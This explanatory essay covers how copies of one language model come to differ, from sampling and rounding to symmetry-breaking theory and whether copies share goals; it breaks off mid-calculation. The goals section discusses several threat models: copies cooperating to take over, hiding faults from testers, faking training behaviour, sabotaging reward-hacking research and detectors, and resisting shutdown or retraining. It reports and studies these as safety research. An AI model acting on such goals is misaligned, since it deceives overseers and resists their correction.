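# How copies of the same AI model come to differ when they work together

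## What a copy of a model is and what can differ between copies

Many AI systems run several copies of one language model side by side. A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training, store what it has learned. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so a company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines to serve all its customers, or start twenty processes that divide up a job for a single customer. Each process is a copy of the model, also called an instance. Each copy works from its own context, which is the text it receives before it acts: instructions, messages so far, results from tools, and any notes the surrounding software has retrieved.

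A copy does not correspond to a particular machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that one chip can process many conversations in parallel, while successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different parts of the country. The context links these steps into one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

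Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives speed as one reason to run many copies of a model. In a research product from the AI company Anthropic, several copies work on parts of a question at the same time, which cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent. Together, the copies also beat a single copy by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test, though they used 3.75 times as much text, and some of the gain surely comes from the extra computation. Separate contexts help too, because a copy working on the fifth subtask doesn't need everything from the first four in its context.

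Other designs have copies work on each other's output. In debate, two copies argue a question before a judge, which may be a third copy. In review, one copy checks what another wrote. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies received an identical prompt to look for security flaws in software and checked one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter made the final ruling. These designs need the copies to do different things, although they start with the same weights and sometimes the same instructions.

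### How a copy produces its next token

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the weights turn the context into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the context and starts again. If $z_i(c)$ is the score of token $i$ in context $c$, its probability is

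$$p_T(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i(c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(c)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-support agent facing a refund dispute has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns below are their probabilities for these tokens. The last column is the agreement rate, the probability that two independent copies pick the same token, which is the sum of the squares of those four probabilities.

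| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

So at temperature 1, two copies with the same weights and the same context make different first moves slightly more often than not.

Only the weights, the context and chance enter the calculation, as Hydari and Iqbal argue. If two copies have the same weights and context, they compute the same scores for the next token, and so the same probabilities. If their random-number generators are also in the same state, both copies get the same draw and pick the same token. Each adds that token to its context, so the contexts still match, and the generators have advanced in step. The same argument applies to every later token, so the two copies write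 the same text. "Chance" here is a stream of numbers from an algorithm, and sampling makes copies differ because each normally gets its own stream.

The argument does assume that equal contexts always produce equal scores. On ordinary servers this is not quite true.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so copies with the same context should match exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 distinct texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and further splits followed. The most common text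 appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match in full less than 8 percent of the time.

A computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A copy's scores therefore shift very slightly with other users' traffic, even though the arithmetic contains no randomness and the same batch run twice gives the same result.

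Small shifts in token scores change the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3 percent of steps where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

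That is a low rate per token, but a long answer has many tokens, and everything after the first change depends on it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under twelve hardware and batch configurations, always choosing the most probable token. The answers diverged at some point on over 90 percent of the problems with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers.

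Operators can remove these rounding differences. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but the time for a separate speed test rose from 26 seconds to 42. Newer routines cause less slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a major Chinese model, describes routines of this kind with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026) reports that two existing deterministic modes slow generation by a factor of 1.59 to 10.3 per token, and presents a method that runs at close to normal speed. For copies that sample at an ordinary temperature, rounding adds little to the differences that sampling already makes. It matters more for copies meant to be perfectly symmetric, with the same weights and inputs and nothing to tell them apart, because theoretical limits on what such copies can do depend on there being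 no stray differences between them.

### Position, memory and history

The remaining sources of difference all work through the context. One is a copy's position in the system, which covers its role label, its place in the turn order, which other copies send it messages, its permissions, its budget and its private information. Another is the memory store, a set of notes that the software keeps outside the model and later feeds back into a copy's context. The last is interaction history, which covers the messages a copy has exchanged with others and the actions it has observed them take.

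A copy's position in a system, such as its permissions, affects what it writes only once text in its context reflects that position. If two copies have the same context and the same random draws, but only one has permission to issue refunds and neither context mentions this, they will still write the same refund command. Their outputs can start to differ only after the software refuses the command from the copy without permission and the refusal is added to that copy's context.

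Suppose two copies receive the refund dispute from the toy example, with the same instructions, empty memory stores and temperature 1. The first copy draws the token for looking up the order, and the second draws the token for escalating. (A real model would write each command as several tokens, and the copies would diverge at the first token that differs.) When the software runs these commands, the first copy gets back an order record showing a late delivery, and the second gets a confirmation that a human will take the case. The first then saves a note that late deliveries qualify for a refund, and the second saves a note that refund disputes go to staff. The next day another customer complains about a late parcel, and the software puts each copy's own note into its context. The first copy is now more likely to pay the refund, and the second is more likely to pass the case on.

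By this point, the random draw that caused the difference no longer matters. Setting the temperature to zero on the second day, or synchronising the random numbers, would not make the copies match again, because their contexts already differ before either writes anything. Hydari and Iqbal describe the general loop, in which the agent's state produces an output, the software interprets the output as an action, the action brings back an observation, and the observation changes the state. Many differences disappear before they have such a lasting effect. Two replies can vary in wording and still lead to the same command. If both copies had written to one shared memory store, each would have had both notes the next morning.

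### Senses in which two AIs can be "the same"

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (Hebbar, 2024) shows that "the same AI" can refer to several properties, and that two AIs can share one of them without sharing the others. People who use the phrase for two copies usually mean that the copies have the same weights. The table lists five of the properties. Claude and GPT, in the second row, are model families from different companies.

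| Sense | Two outputs share it when | Case where another sense fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same weights produced both | Two copies work on different parts of a maths problem: same weights, different contexts |
| Context | both continue the same text | Claude and GPT take turns in one transcript: same context, different weights |
| Activations | both build on the same internal computations | One model plays several sides of a game in one transcript, and training scores each side separately: same activations, different rewards |
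| Memory | both have access to the same store of notes | Separate conversations draw on one notebook: same memory, different contexts |
| Reward | training gives both the same score | Training scores Claude and GPT as a single player: same reward, different weights |

Copies of a model may have identical weights or only similar ones. For example, a monitor and the model it watches may come from the same original training run but have slightly different weights because each had its own further training. Hebbar also lists a shared role in training, as when a model learns to write code in one kind of context and to criticise code in another, but is unsure how much this matters.

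Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token, and they depend on every token before it. Suppose a model writes some code and then, later in the same transcript, receives an instruction to check it for security flaws. The activations from the writing stage remain available during the check, so if they contain a signal to let a flaw through, the checking stage can pick it up. If the instruction comes at the very top of the transcript instead, the model has to recompute the activations for everything after it, and the old ones are gone even though the code is word for word the same. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links to earlier positions behind the prediction at token 101. Copies in separate conversations have no such links to each other, apart from any opening text that they share.

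A comment under Hebbar's post adds "revealed identity", meaning whether an AI thinks of another as itself and cooperates with it on that basis. Identical weights do not guarantee this. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), ordinary models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1 percent of responses, while a variant whose self-conception centred on its weights did so in 70 percent. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI could coherently identify with the instance, the model or the persona, and reports that different models tend to favour different ones.

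### Divergence and drift

Copies diverge when they come to differ, and it matters whether they differ in behaviour, beliefs or goals. The two support copies diverged in behaviour at their first command. Once their notes about late deliveries differed, they had also diverged in something like belief. There is no sign in the story that they diverged in goals, since both were still trying to settle refund disputes as instructed.

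Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some direct evidence that copies can differ in their beliefs. They treat a belief as a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, that predicts its other answers. To compare copies, they had a model reason about a case, such as how likely it is that a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights and the question stayed the same, so chance in the reasoning was enough to give copies different beliefs. Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped to predict decisions that followed another, which suggests that copies stay broadly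 alike. This part of the study covered only two models, neither a frontier model, and "half" is a rough average over three subject areas.

It is harder to establish that copies have different goals, because copies with the same goal but different information will also act differently. Sometimes the system assigns them different goals, as when Anthropic told three copies to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. Less obviously, the same instruction, such as "finish your task", can give each copy a different goal because each has a different task.

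Drift is a copy's change from its own starting point, while divergence is a difference between copies. Either can occur without the other. A hundred copies that read the same forum for a week might all drift in the same direction and end up as alike as they began. Two copies with different role labels can differ from their first message even though neither has changed. A study that follows one long-running copy and finds that its behavior has changed has therefore shown only drift. To show divergence, it would have to compare at least two copies and check that they differ more than fresh copies do from sampling alone.

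## Theory: what identical agents can do with nothing to tell them apart

In a matching task, copies working together succeed only if they all make the same choice, such as which file format to use for their shared output. In a splitting task, they succeed only if their choices differ, as when two copies should search different rooms. If the copies are perfectly symmetric, matching can be trivial and splitting can be impossible. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of splitting decades before language models existed, because they wanted identical machines on a network to take on different roles.

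### Identical processors on a ring

A network often needs a leader, a machine that makes decisions for the others. If every machine has a serial number, the one with the highest number can lead. But Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives examples where this doesn't work: Lego MindStorm chips have no such number, and for machines on a FireWire bus, sending one may take too many resources. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical, deterministic processors on a ring cannot elect a leader, whatever program they run.

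Suppose four processors sit in a circle, run the same program and send messages to their neighbours. *Leader Election*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives the argument for processors that work in step:

1. All four processors start in the same state.
2. In each round, a processor's state determines the messages it sends. The states are equal, so all four send the same messages.
3. Each processor therefore also receives the same messages as the others.
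4. Each computes its new state from its old state and the messages it received. These are the same for all four, so the new states are equal too.
5. The same reasoning covers every later round. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all four do so in that round.

The processors can exchange any number of messages, but each always sends the same messages as the others. Knowing how many processors there are doesn't help, and neither does being able to tell left from right. The argument also applies to other symmetric networks, such as one where every processor is linked to every other. It fails on a star, where the processor in the middle has more links than the rest and can therefore become the leader.

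Real processors do not run perfectly in step. Angluin's own argument, as Itai and Rodeh retell it in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, requires only that processors on opposite sides of the ring stay in the same state. When one of them decides that it is the leader, the one opposite does too. Uneven delays might put the two in different states, but no program can count on that, because the delays might also be even.

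Two copies of a language model at temperature zero fit this description if the server's arithmetic is fully repeatable. The context corresponds to the processor's state. Suppose both copies are told to divide a report between them, and each writes to the other, "I'll take the first half." Each then sees that the other wants the first half and replies, "Fine, I'll take the second." They can go on like this until the budget runs out, because the messages each copy has sent and received, as listed in its context, match the other's word for word.

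*LoopBench* (2025) gives language models a related problem. Rings of 3, 5 or 11 agents repeatedly choose between two colours, with each agent trying to differ from its neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, at least two neighbours always match, so the aim is to have few matches. The study excludes deterministic greedy rules from its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings. For example, if every agent starts red and switches whenever a neighbour has its colour, the whole ring alternates between blue and red forever. One of the study's baseline rules updates a colour only with probability 0.3, so that neighbours don't always switch together.

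### Breaking the tie with coins

Itai and Rodeh use the same remedy for leader election. They give each processor its own random-number generator and run the election in phases. If $a$ processors are still in the running, each becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, so all the processors can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, all $a$ processors try again.

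For two copies this amounts to flipping fair coins until the results differ. Two of the four possible outcomes separate them, so each round succeeds with probability 1/2. If $E$ is the average number of rounds, the copies always use one round and then, half the time, are back where they began:

$$E = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E, \qquad \text{so } E = 2$$

There is no fixed limit on how long this can take, but the chance of still being tied after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. Larger groups hardly need more phases. The average number approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows, though each phase takes longer.

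The processors do need a rough count of how many of them there are. In a ring of six, each processor might by chance draw the same random numbers as the one opposite. Each then receives the same messages as it would in a ring of three, so a program that always finishes with one leader on a ring of three can finish with two on a ring of six. Itai and Rodeh show that the processors can avoid this if they are given the ring's size to within a factor of two.

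The coins also have to be private. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) point out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* that a random number visible to every agent doesn't break the symmetry, because all the agents respond to it in the same way. Their examples of identical agents include copies of one AI model started from the same prompt. Copies whose random-number generators start from the same seed have the same problem. Shared randomness becomes useful once the copies have names. If they are called 1 and 2, they can both apply the same random shuffle to the list of tasks, and each take the task at its own number.

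Even private coins are of limited use if the copies never learn whether their choices collided. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule called musical chairs, in which each agent picks options at random until it receives a reward, then stays with the option that earned it. The rule works when two agents on the same option get nothing, because an agent that receives a reward then knows it is alone. If a collision looks the same as a success, no rule can reliably break the symmetry. Two agents choosing between two roles then have at most a one-in-two chance of ending up in different roles, however long they continue.

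If copies can exchange messages, one round is usually enough to tell them apart. Each generates a string of random bits and sends it to the others, and all of them rank the strings by the same rule. With ten bits each, two copies have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a tie. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) proves that for $n$ identical players with $n$ actions, the chance that all choose different actions equals the chance that such an exchange gives them an agreed order. Having the copies act in turn therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless something outside the group decides who goes first.

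Patil and colleagues also built the exchange into a neural network. Each agent draws a random number at every step and ignores the agents with lower numbers. On a two-player splitting task, teams trained this way always succeeded, while teams with a shared deterministic policy succeeded about half the time. The random numbers help because every agent applies the same rule to them. When the researchers replaced the ranking with unstructured noise, the agents won none of their simulated battles.

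### One choice without messages

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which two players each pick one of $n$ options at the same time, without talking. In the matching version, both get 1 if they pick the same option and 0 otherwise. In the splitting version, both get 1 if they pick different options.

A player who picks uniformly at random from $n$ options matches the other player with probability $1/n$, whatever the other does. This guarantees an average payoff of $1/n$ in the matching task and $(n-1)/n$ in the splitting task. No strategy guarantees more, because if the other player picks uniformly, the first player can't change the odds. With eight options, the guarantees are 12.5 percent for matching and 87.5 percent for splitting, so splitting looks much easier.

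Copies of a deterministic program with the same input make the same choice, so they always match and never split. In general, the payoff in a matching task is the agreement rate, and the payoff in a splitting task is one minus the agreement rate.

The guarantees for matching are low because they ignore the names of the options. Ballestero and colleagues use a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Most people say "heads", so they do far better than chance. If the names meant nothing, this game would be equivalent to one in which the players must give different answers, since relabelling one player's coin turns one game into the other. But the names can't help identical players give different answers, because if "heads" stands out to one copy, it stands out to the other. The players can use the names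 for this only if something distinguishes them, such as age, in which case they could be told that the older player says "heads".

### Limits for agents that share one distribution

Most language models sample their answers, so their copies lie somewhere between deterministic programs and perfect coins. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, find the limits for $N$ agents that choose among $K$ targets at the same moment. The agents draw independently, but all from the same probability distribution $p$. The probabilities that all the choices differ and that all are the same satisfy

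$$P_{\text{split}} \le \prod_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{K}\right), \qquad P_{\text{match}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^N \le 1$$

Agents are most likely to split when each picks uniformly at random from the $K$ targets. The first agent can pick any target, the second avoids that target with probability $1-1/K$, the third avoids both with probability $1-2/K$, and so on. The same calculation gives the chance that no two people in a room share a birthday. Agents are certain to match when they all pick a single target with probability 1.

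With eight targets, the chance that every agent picks a different one is at most 87.5 percent for two agents, 21 percent for five and 0.24 percent for eight. These limits depend only on the numbers of agents and targets, so a better model, prompt or temperature cannot raise them as long as the agents all choose from the same distribution.

Copies can also fall far below the limit. Suppose two copies independently choose between two targets, and both favour the same target, each picking it with probability 0.9. They choose different targets with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If each flipped a fair coin, they would choose different targets half the time. If they kept trying with the same odds until they separated, they would need 5.6 rounds on average, compared with two for fair coins.

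The same two copies match 82 percent of the time. For any pair, the chances of matching and splitting add up to one, so a change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Raising the temperature makes copies match less often and therefore split more often, as in Hydari and Iqbal's refund example. An operator can tune copies for tasks that need matching or tasks that need splitting, but at any single setting they will do part of a mixed job less well.

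Yuan and colleagues also consider a longer job in which two agents must take all eight targets, and a target counts only if exactly one agent selects it. The fastest possible team needs four steps, with 8, 6, 4 and 2 targets left at the start of each. The chance that all four steps succeed is at most

$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

This figure assumes that the agents keep drawing from the same distribution after their first success, but they don't have to. Once one copy has taken the red ball and the other the blue, their histories differ. Both could follow the rule that whoever took the ball listed earlier keeps to the earlier half of the remaining list and the other keeps to the later half. Every later step would then succeed, so the chance of finishing in four steps would rise to 7/8. If the copies may retry after a collision, the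 job takes about 5.7 steps on average with uniform draws throughout and about 4.1 with the rule, while a single agent needs eight. Symmetry therefore limits the copies at the first step, and after that they lose time only if they don't use the difference in their histories.

### When the distributions differ

Copies with different role labels or different information may draw from different distributions. Yuan and colleagues measure the gap between agents $i$ and $j$ by the total variation distance

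$$\delta_{ij} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\left(p_k^{(i)}, p_k^{(j)}\right)$$

The sum is the overlap of the two distributions. A distance of 0 means that they are identical, and a distance of 1 means that no target is possible for both agents. If $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances between any pair in the group, then

$$P_{\text{split}} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\delta_{\min})^2}{K}, \qquad P_{\text{match}} \le 1 - \delta_{\max}$$

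The limit on matching holds because two agents both pick target $k$ with probability $p_k^{(i)} p_k^{(j)}$, which is never more than the smaller of the two factors, so the sum over all targets is at most the overlap. For splitting, the chance of a collision is at least the overlap squared, divided by $K$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With two agents and eight targets, the limits are as follows.

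| Distance between the agents | Highest possible chance of splitting | Highest possible chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.930 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.992 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agents whose distributions are at a distance of 1 always choose different targets, because they have no target in common. Even at a distance of 0, they may not match. Two copies that each choose uniformly among eight targets have identical distributions but match only one time in eight. To match reliably, both must put most of their probability on the same target.

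A team that has to share some targets and divide others therefore needs a distance that changes with the task. A role label can provide this only if the copies use it to make different choices. The labels "leader" and "follower" distinguish two copies but don't specify which ball either should take, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments the labels alone did not separate copies at temperature zero. The copies also need a common rule, such as "the leader starts from the top of the list and the follower from the bottom". The same rule can send both copies to the top of the list when a target needs two agents.

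### Predicting a twin

In a splitting task, identical copies can't avoid a collision by predicting each other's choice and picking something else, as a person might try to do. Suppose a copy leans towards the red ball. It predicts that its twin leans towards red too, so it switches to blue. The twin reasons the same way and also switches to blue. If both foresee the switch, both go back to red. Further levels of prediction can change which ball they choose, but both still choose the same one.

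The reason is that a prediction is itself part of what a copy computes from its context. With the same context and no chance involved, the two copies make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way. As Yuan and colleagues put it, the prediction gives a copy back the reasoning it already had. (In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, some philosophers treat this mirroring as a reason to cooperate.)

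Sampling can make the copies' predictions differ by chance, so they sometimes choose differently. This can hurt them in a matching task, where they must choose the same target. When one target clearly stands out, both copies predict it and choose it. When several stand out equally, each copy's choice depends on its own random draws, so the two may choose different targets.

A copy that knows its partner is identical can still work out that its best plan for splitting is to choose uniformly at random. But it then needs a way to randomise, and Ballestero and colleagues note that language models have difficulty doing this. A copy with a random-number tool could use that instead, provided its twin's tool gives independent numbers.

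### Which real systems meet the assumptions

The limits on a single choice apply when the copies choose simultaneously, exchange no messages and receive the same inputs. Angluin's theorem allows any number of messages but requires deterministic processors. Few systems meet either set of conditions for long.

Repeated sampling comes closest to the case of identical agents with nothing to tell them apart. If a user sends one prompt to a model a hundred times to collect varied ideas, the hundred copies choose independently from the same distribution, and any repeated ideas are collisions. The 45 copies that searched for security flaws in Anthropic's experiment also started from an identical prompt, but they shared a forum. Once a copy can read there what another has found, it can use that information to look elsewhere.

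Separate organisations can also create these conditions unintentionally. Ballestero and colleagues mention hiring, pricing and trading as areas where people and firms rely on AI for decisions that affect one another. Two employers might use the same model to screen the same applicants without seeing each other's shortlists. Their instructions would rarely match word for word, so the limits for slightly different distributions apply. Teams of robots or vehicles may also be unable to communicate reliably, but each would normally see the scene from its own angle, which makes splitting easier and matching harder.

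Most systems in which copies work on a shared job have a central program that starts the copies and can give each one a different name or task. Differences in timing can also distinguish them. Blanchard and Guerraoui show in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that when the model includes time, identical processes can acquire distinct names under much weaker assumptions than an uneven network or perfect coins. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which a device randomly gives one of two users a 0 and the other a 1. A single use breaks the symmetry, even though the device transmits nothing about what either user did. A shared task list on which the first claim wins also breaks the symmetry, because the server has to process one copy's request before the other's, even when the requests are identical.

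## Theory: whether copies share goals

The copies in the puzzles above aim for the same outcome and only have trouble reaching it. Copies with identical instructions may also aim for different outcomes if each copy's goal refers to the copy itself.

A shared goal is a goal about the world that stays the same whichever copy holds it. It can be written as a utility function $u(w)$, which scores each way $w$ the world might turn out. An indexical goal refers to the copy that holds it, so its utility function is $u(w, i)$, where $i$ is that copy. "The team should find as many flaws as possible" is a shared goal, while "I should find as many flaws as possible" is indexical.

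Suppose two copies are searching a program for security flaws and have one unit of computing time left. Copy 1 would find 10 more flaws with it, and copy 2 would find 4.

| Who gets the time | Shared goal (flaws found in total) | Copy 1's indexical goal (flaws it finds itself) | Copy 2's indexical goal (flaws it finds itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With the shared goal, both copies want copy 1 to have the time. With the indexical goal, each copy wants the time for itself, even though both run the same code on the same instruction. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs are identical only if "my country" isn't replaced with the country's name.

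Copies with a shared goal could also disagree over how to split the time, if copy 2 wrongly expected to find 20 flaws. But they would agree once they pooled their information, whereas copies with indexical goals would still disagree. Peaceful behaviour doesn't show which kind of goal the copies have either, because copies with indexical goals may split the time just to avoid wasting it on a fight.

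### Which goals training might produce

In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is called an episode and gets a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might come to care about reward for its own sake. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* considers which reward it would care about. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about the score for the current episode, which is an indexical goal. A beyond-episode reward-seeker cares about a wider total, such as the reward of every copy with the same weights, and those copies share that goal.

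Models whose goals extend beyond the current episode are probably more dangerous. Their copies would have a reason to help one another take over, and to hide their faults from testers so that the model is deployed, whereas a copy that cares only about its current score gains nothing from doing either.

Some features of training initially favour the wider goal of reward for every copy. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name. Developers then train the model to have a consistent character. Anthropic, for example, describes the character it wants in Claude's constitution, and aims to give Claude "a stable foundation of identity". By the time a model starts to pursue reward, "my reward" may therefore mean the reward of every copy.

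Later training can penalize this wider concern for other copies, but only if episodes affect one another. In a method called confessions, a model attempts a task and then, in a separate episode, has to report honestly how it did the task. A copy that wants future copies to go on cheating has a reason to leave the cheat out of its confession, but leaving it out lowers its reward. If copies work on one codebase and each is scored on its own subtask, a copy loses reward whenever it stops to help another. When episodes are isolated, caring about other copies doesn't reduce reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

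A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also learn to protect its goal by behaving during training exactly as an on-episode reward-seeker would. To do this, it would need to understand the training process well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning, such as "seek reward only while it serves my goal". If that condition never changes what the model does in training, the extra reasoning may fade.

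For near-future models that pursue reward, the essay on reward-seeking ends with a 55 percent credence that they seek it only within the current episode, 25 percent that they seek it beyond the episode and protect that goal, and 20 percent that they seek it beyond the episode but don't protect the goal. These figures are one author's judgement. One reason for the 55 percent figure is that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance.

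The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke has raised two objections to expecting indexical goals. One concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and, as Anthropic describes it, to model the personas behind the text. Some people expect this stage to produce indexical goals, but Meinke thinks the same reasoning could equally favour goals about something in the real world. As evidence he cites an experimental model that had learned to value reward and then tried to sabotage research against reward hacking (passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task). The sabotage could only help later copies. The essay on reward-seeking cites a similar case, in which a model wrote a deliberately weak prompt for a reward-hacking detector that nobody would apply to the model's own episode. Both cases are weak evidence about ordinary models, because researchers had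 set out to produce a model that reward-hacks.

Meinke accepts that training copies against one another could push them towards indexical goals. His other objection is that a model also learns to hand parts of a job to copies of itself, and to continue from a summary when its context fills up. Training on these tasks rewards the model for treating other instances as itself, and Meinke expects current training to include much more of this than of rivalry between copies.

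This seems to be the better guide to near-future models, if he is right about the mix. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) offers some support, relaying OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more inclined to defer to other agents. But an agent that defers to another may not share its goal. It may do what the other asks because training rewarded obedience, without caring whether the other's project succeeds.

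### What "I" refers to

The Pando problem in AI safety is the question of whether the individual in an AI system is the instance, the character it plays or the model underneath. The name comes from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that the rest stay standing if someone cuts it down, but the whole grove can also be considered one organism.

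The answer decides who counts as a rival. If a goal mentions "me", the table shows which other systems that word covers.

| "Me" refers to | Another copy playing the same character | Same weights playing a different character | New weights trained to play the same character |
|---|---|---|---|
| This instance | No | No | No |
| The character | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |

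The goal "keep me running" has different implications depending on what a copy identifies with. A copy that identifies with its instance has a reason to prolong the conversation. One that identifies with the weights can let the conversation end but has a reason to object to retraining. One that identifies with the character might accept even a replacement model, provided the character survives. Copies that identify with their weights all substitute the same value for $i$ in the utility function, so they share the goal, although its wording is indexical and a different model would not share it.

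Models have no settled view of themselves. *The Artificial Self* lists pressures that shape this view: the demands of capable work, the convenience of users and developers, whether an identity holds up under reflection, and selection for systems that persist and spread. It also predicts that the view will settle as models train more on text from other AIs and less on human text. The essay on reward-seeking speculates that reflection might favour the wider identities, since a model could come to regard the line between one episode and the next as arbitrary.

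Safety schemes that set copies against each other, such as debate, also depend on whether the copies share goals. Game theory can predict what the players will do only after someone specifies who the players are. Two debaters that each identify with their own instance may compete as planned, but two that identify with their shared weights may not treat the debate as a contest.

### Cooperation without shared goals

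Even copies with fully indexical goals might cooperate because they reason alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a version of Hofstadter's example. Twenty people, who each care only about their own bank balance, get the same letter and must answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people 2 dollars, while answering D earns the person 5 dollars. In the letter, the organiser explains that they were picked because they think in similar ways about such problems.

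Whatever the others do, a participant gets 5 dollars more by answering D than by answering C. But if all 20 answer D, they get 5 dollars each, whereas they would get 38 each if all answered C. Oesterheld argues for C, because a participant who answers C should expect more of the other like-minded participants to do the same. Oesterheld's argument looks strongest when the other 19 are exact copies in exactly the same circumstances. Then all 20 give the same answer, so the only possible payoffs are 38 dollars each for C and 5 dollars each for D.

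Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by its effects, reject this reasoning. They argue that a copy's cooperation is evidence that the others cooperate too but doesn't cause them to. D pays 5 dollars more whatever the others answer. The dispute is over whether a choice should take account of what it is evidence for or only of what it causes, and making the copies more alike doesn't settle it.

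The two sides disagree less if someone can act before the copying. Armstrong points out that a common ancestor of the copies would want them all to cooperate. An ancestor that follows causal decision theory could bind its future copies to cooperate, since this would cause them to do so. The ancestor would need to know that it was going to be copied, and the copies would need to remember the commitment or have it built in.

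Armstrong's own proposal relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that come true if all the agents hold them. For example, if two copies in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because both copies then defect to exploit each other and so choose alike. An agent following Armstrong's theory accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. Armstrong claims only that the theory brings gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

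### How alike the copies have to be

The twin prisoner's dilemma makes it possible to calculate how much similarity this argument needs. Two copies each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each cares only about its own payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Copy defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more in both columns, so a causal decision theorist defects. Now suppose that a copy does count its choice as evidence, and believes that its twin will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoffs are

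$$E(\text{cooperate}) = 3p, \qquad E(\text{defect}) = p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

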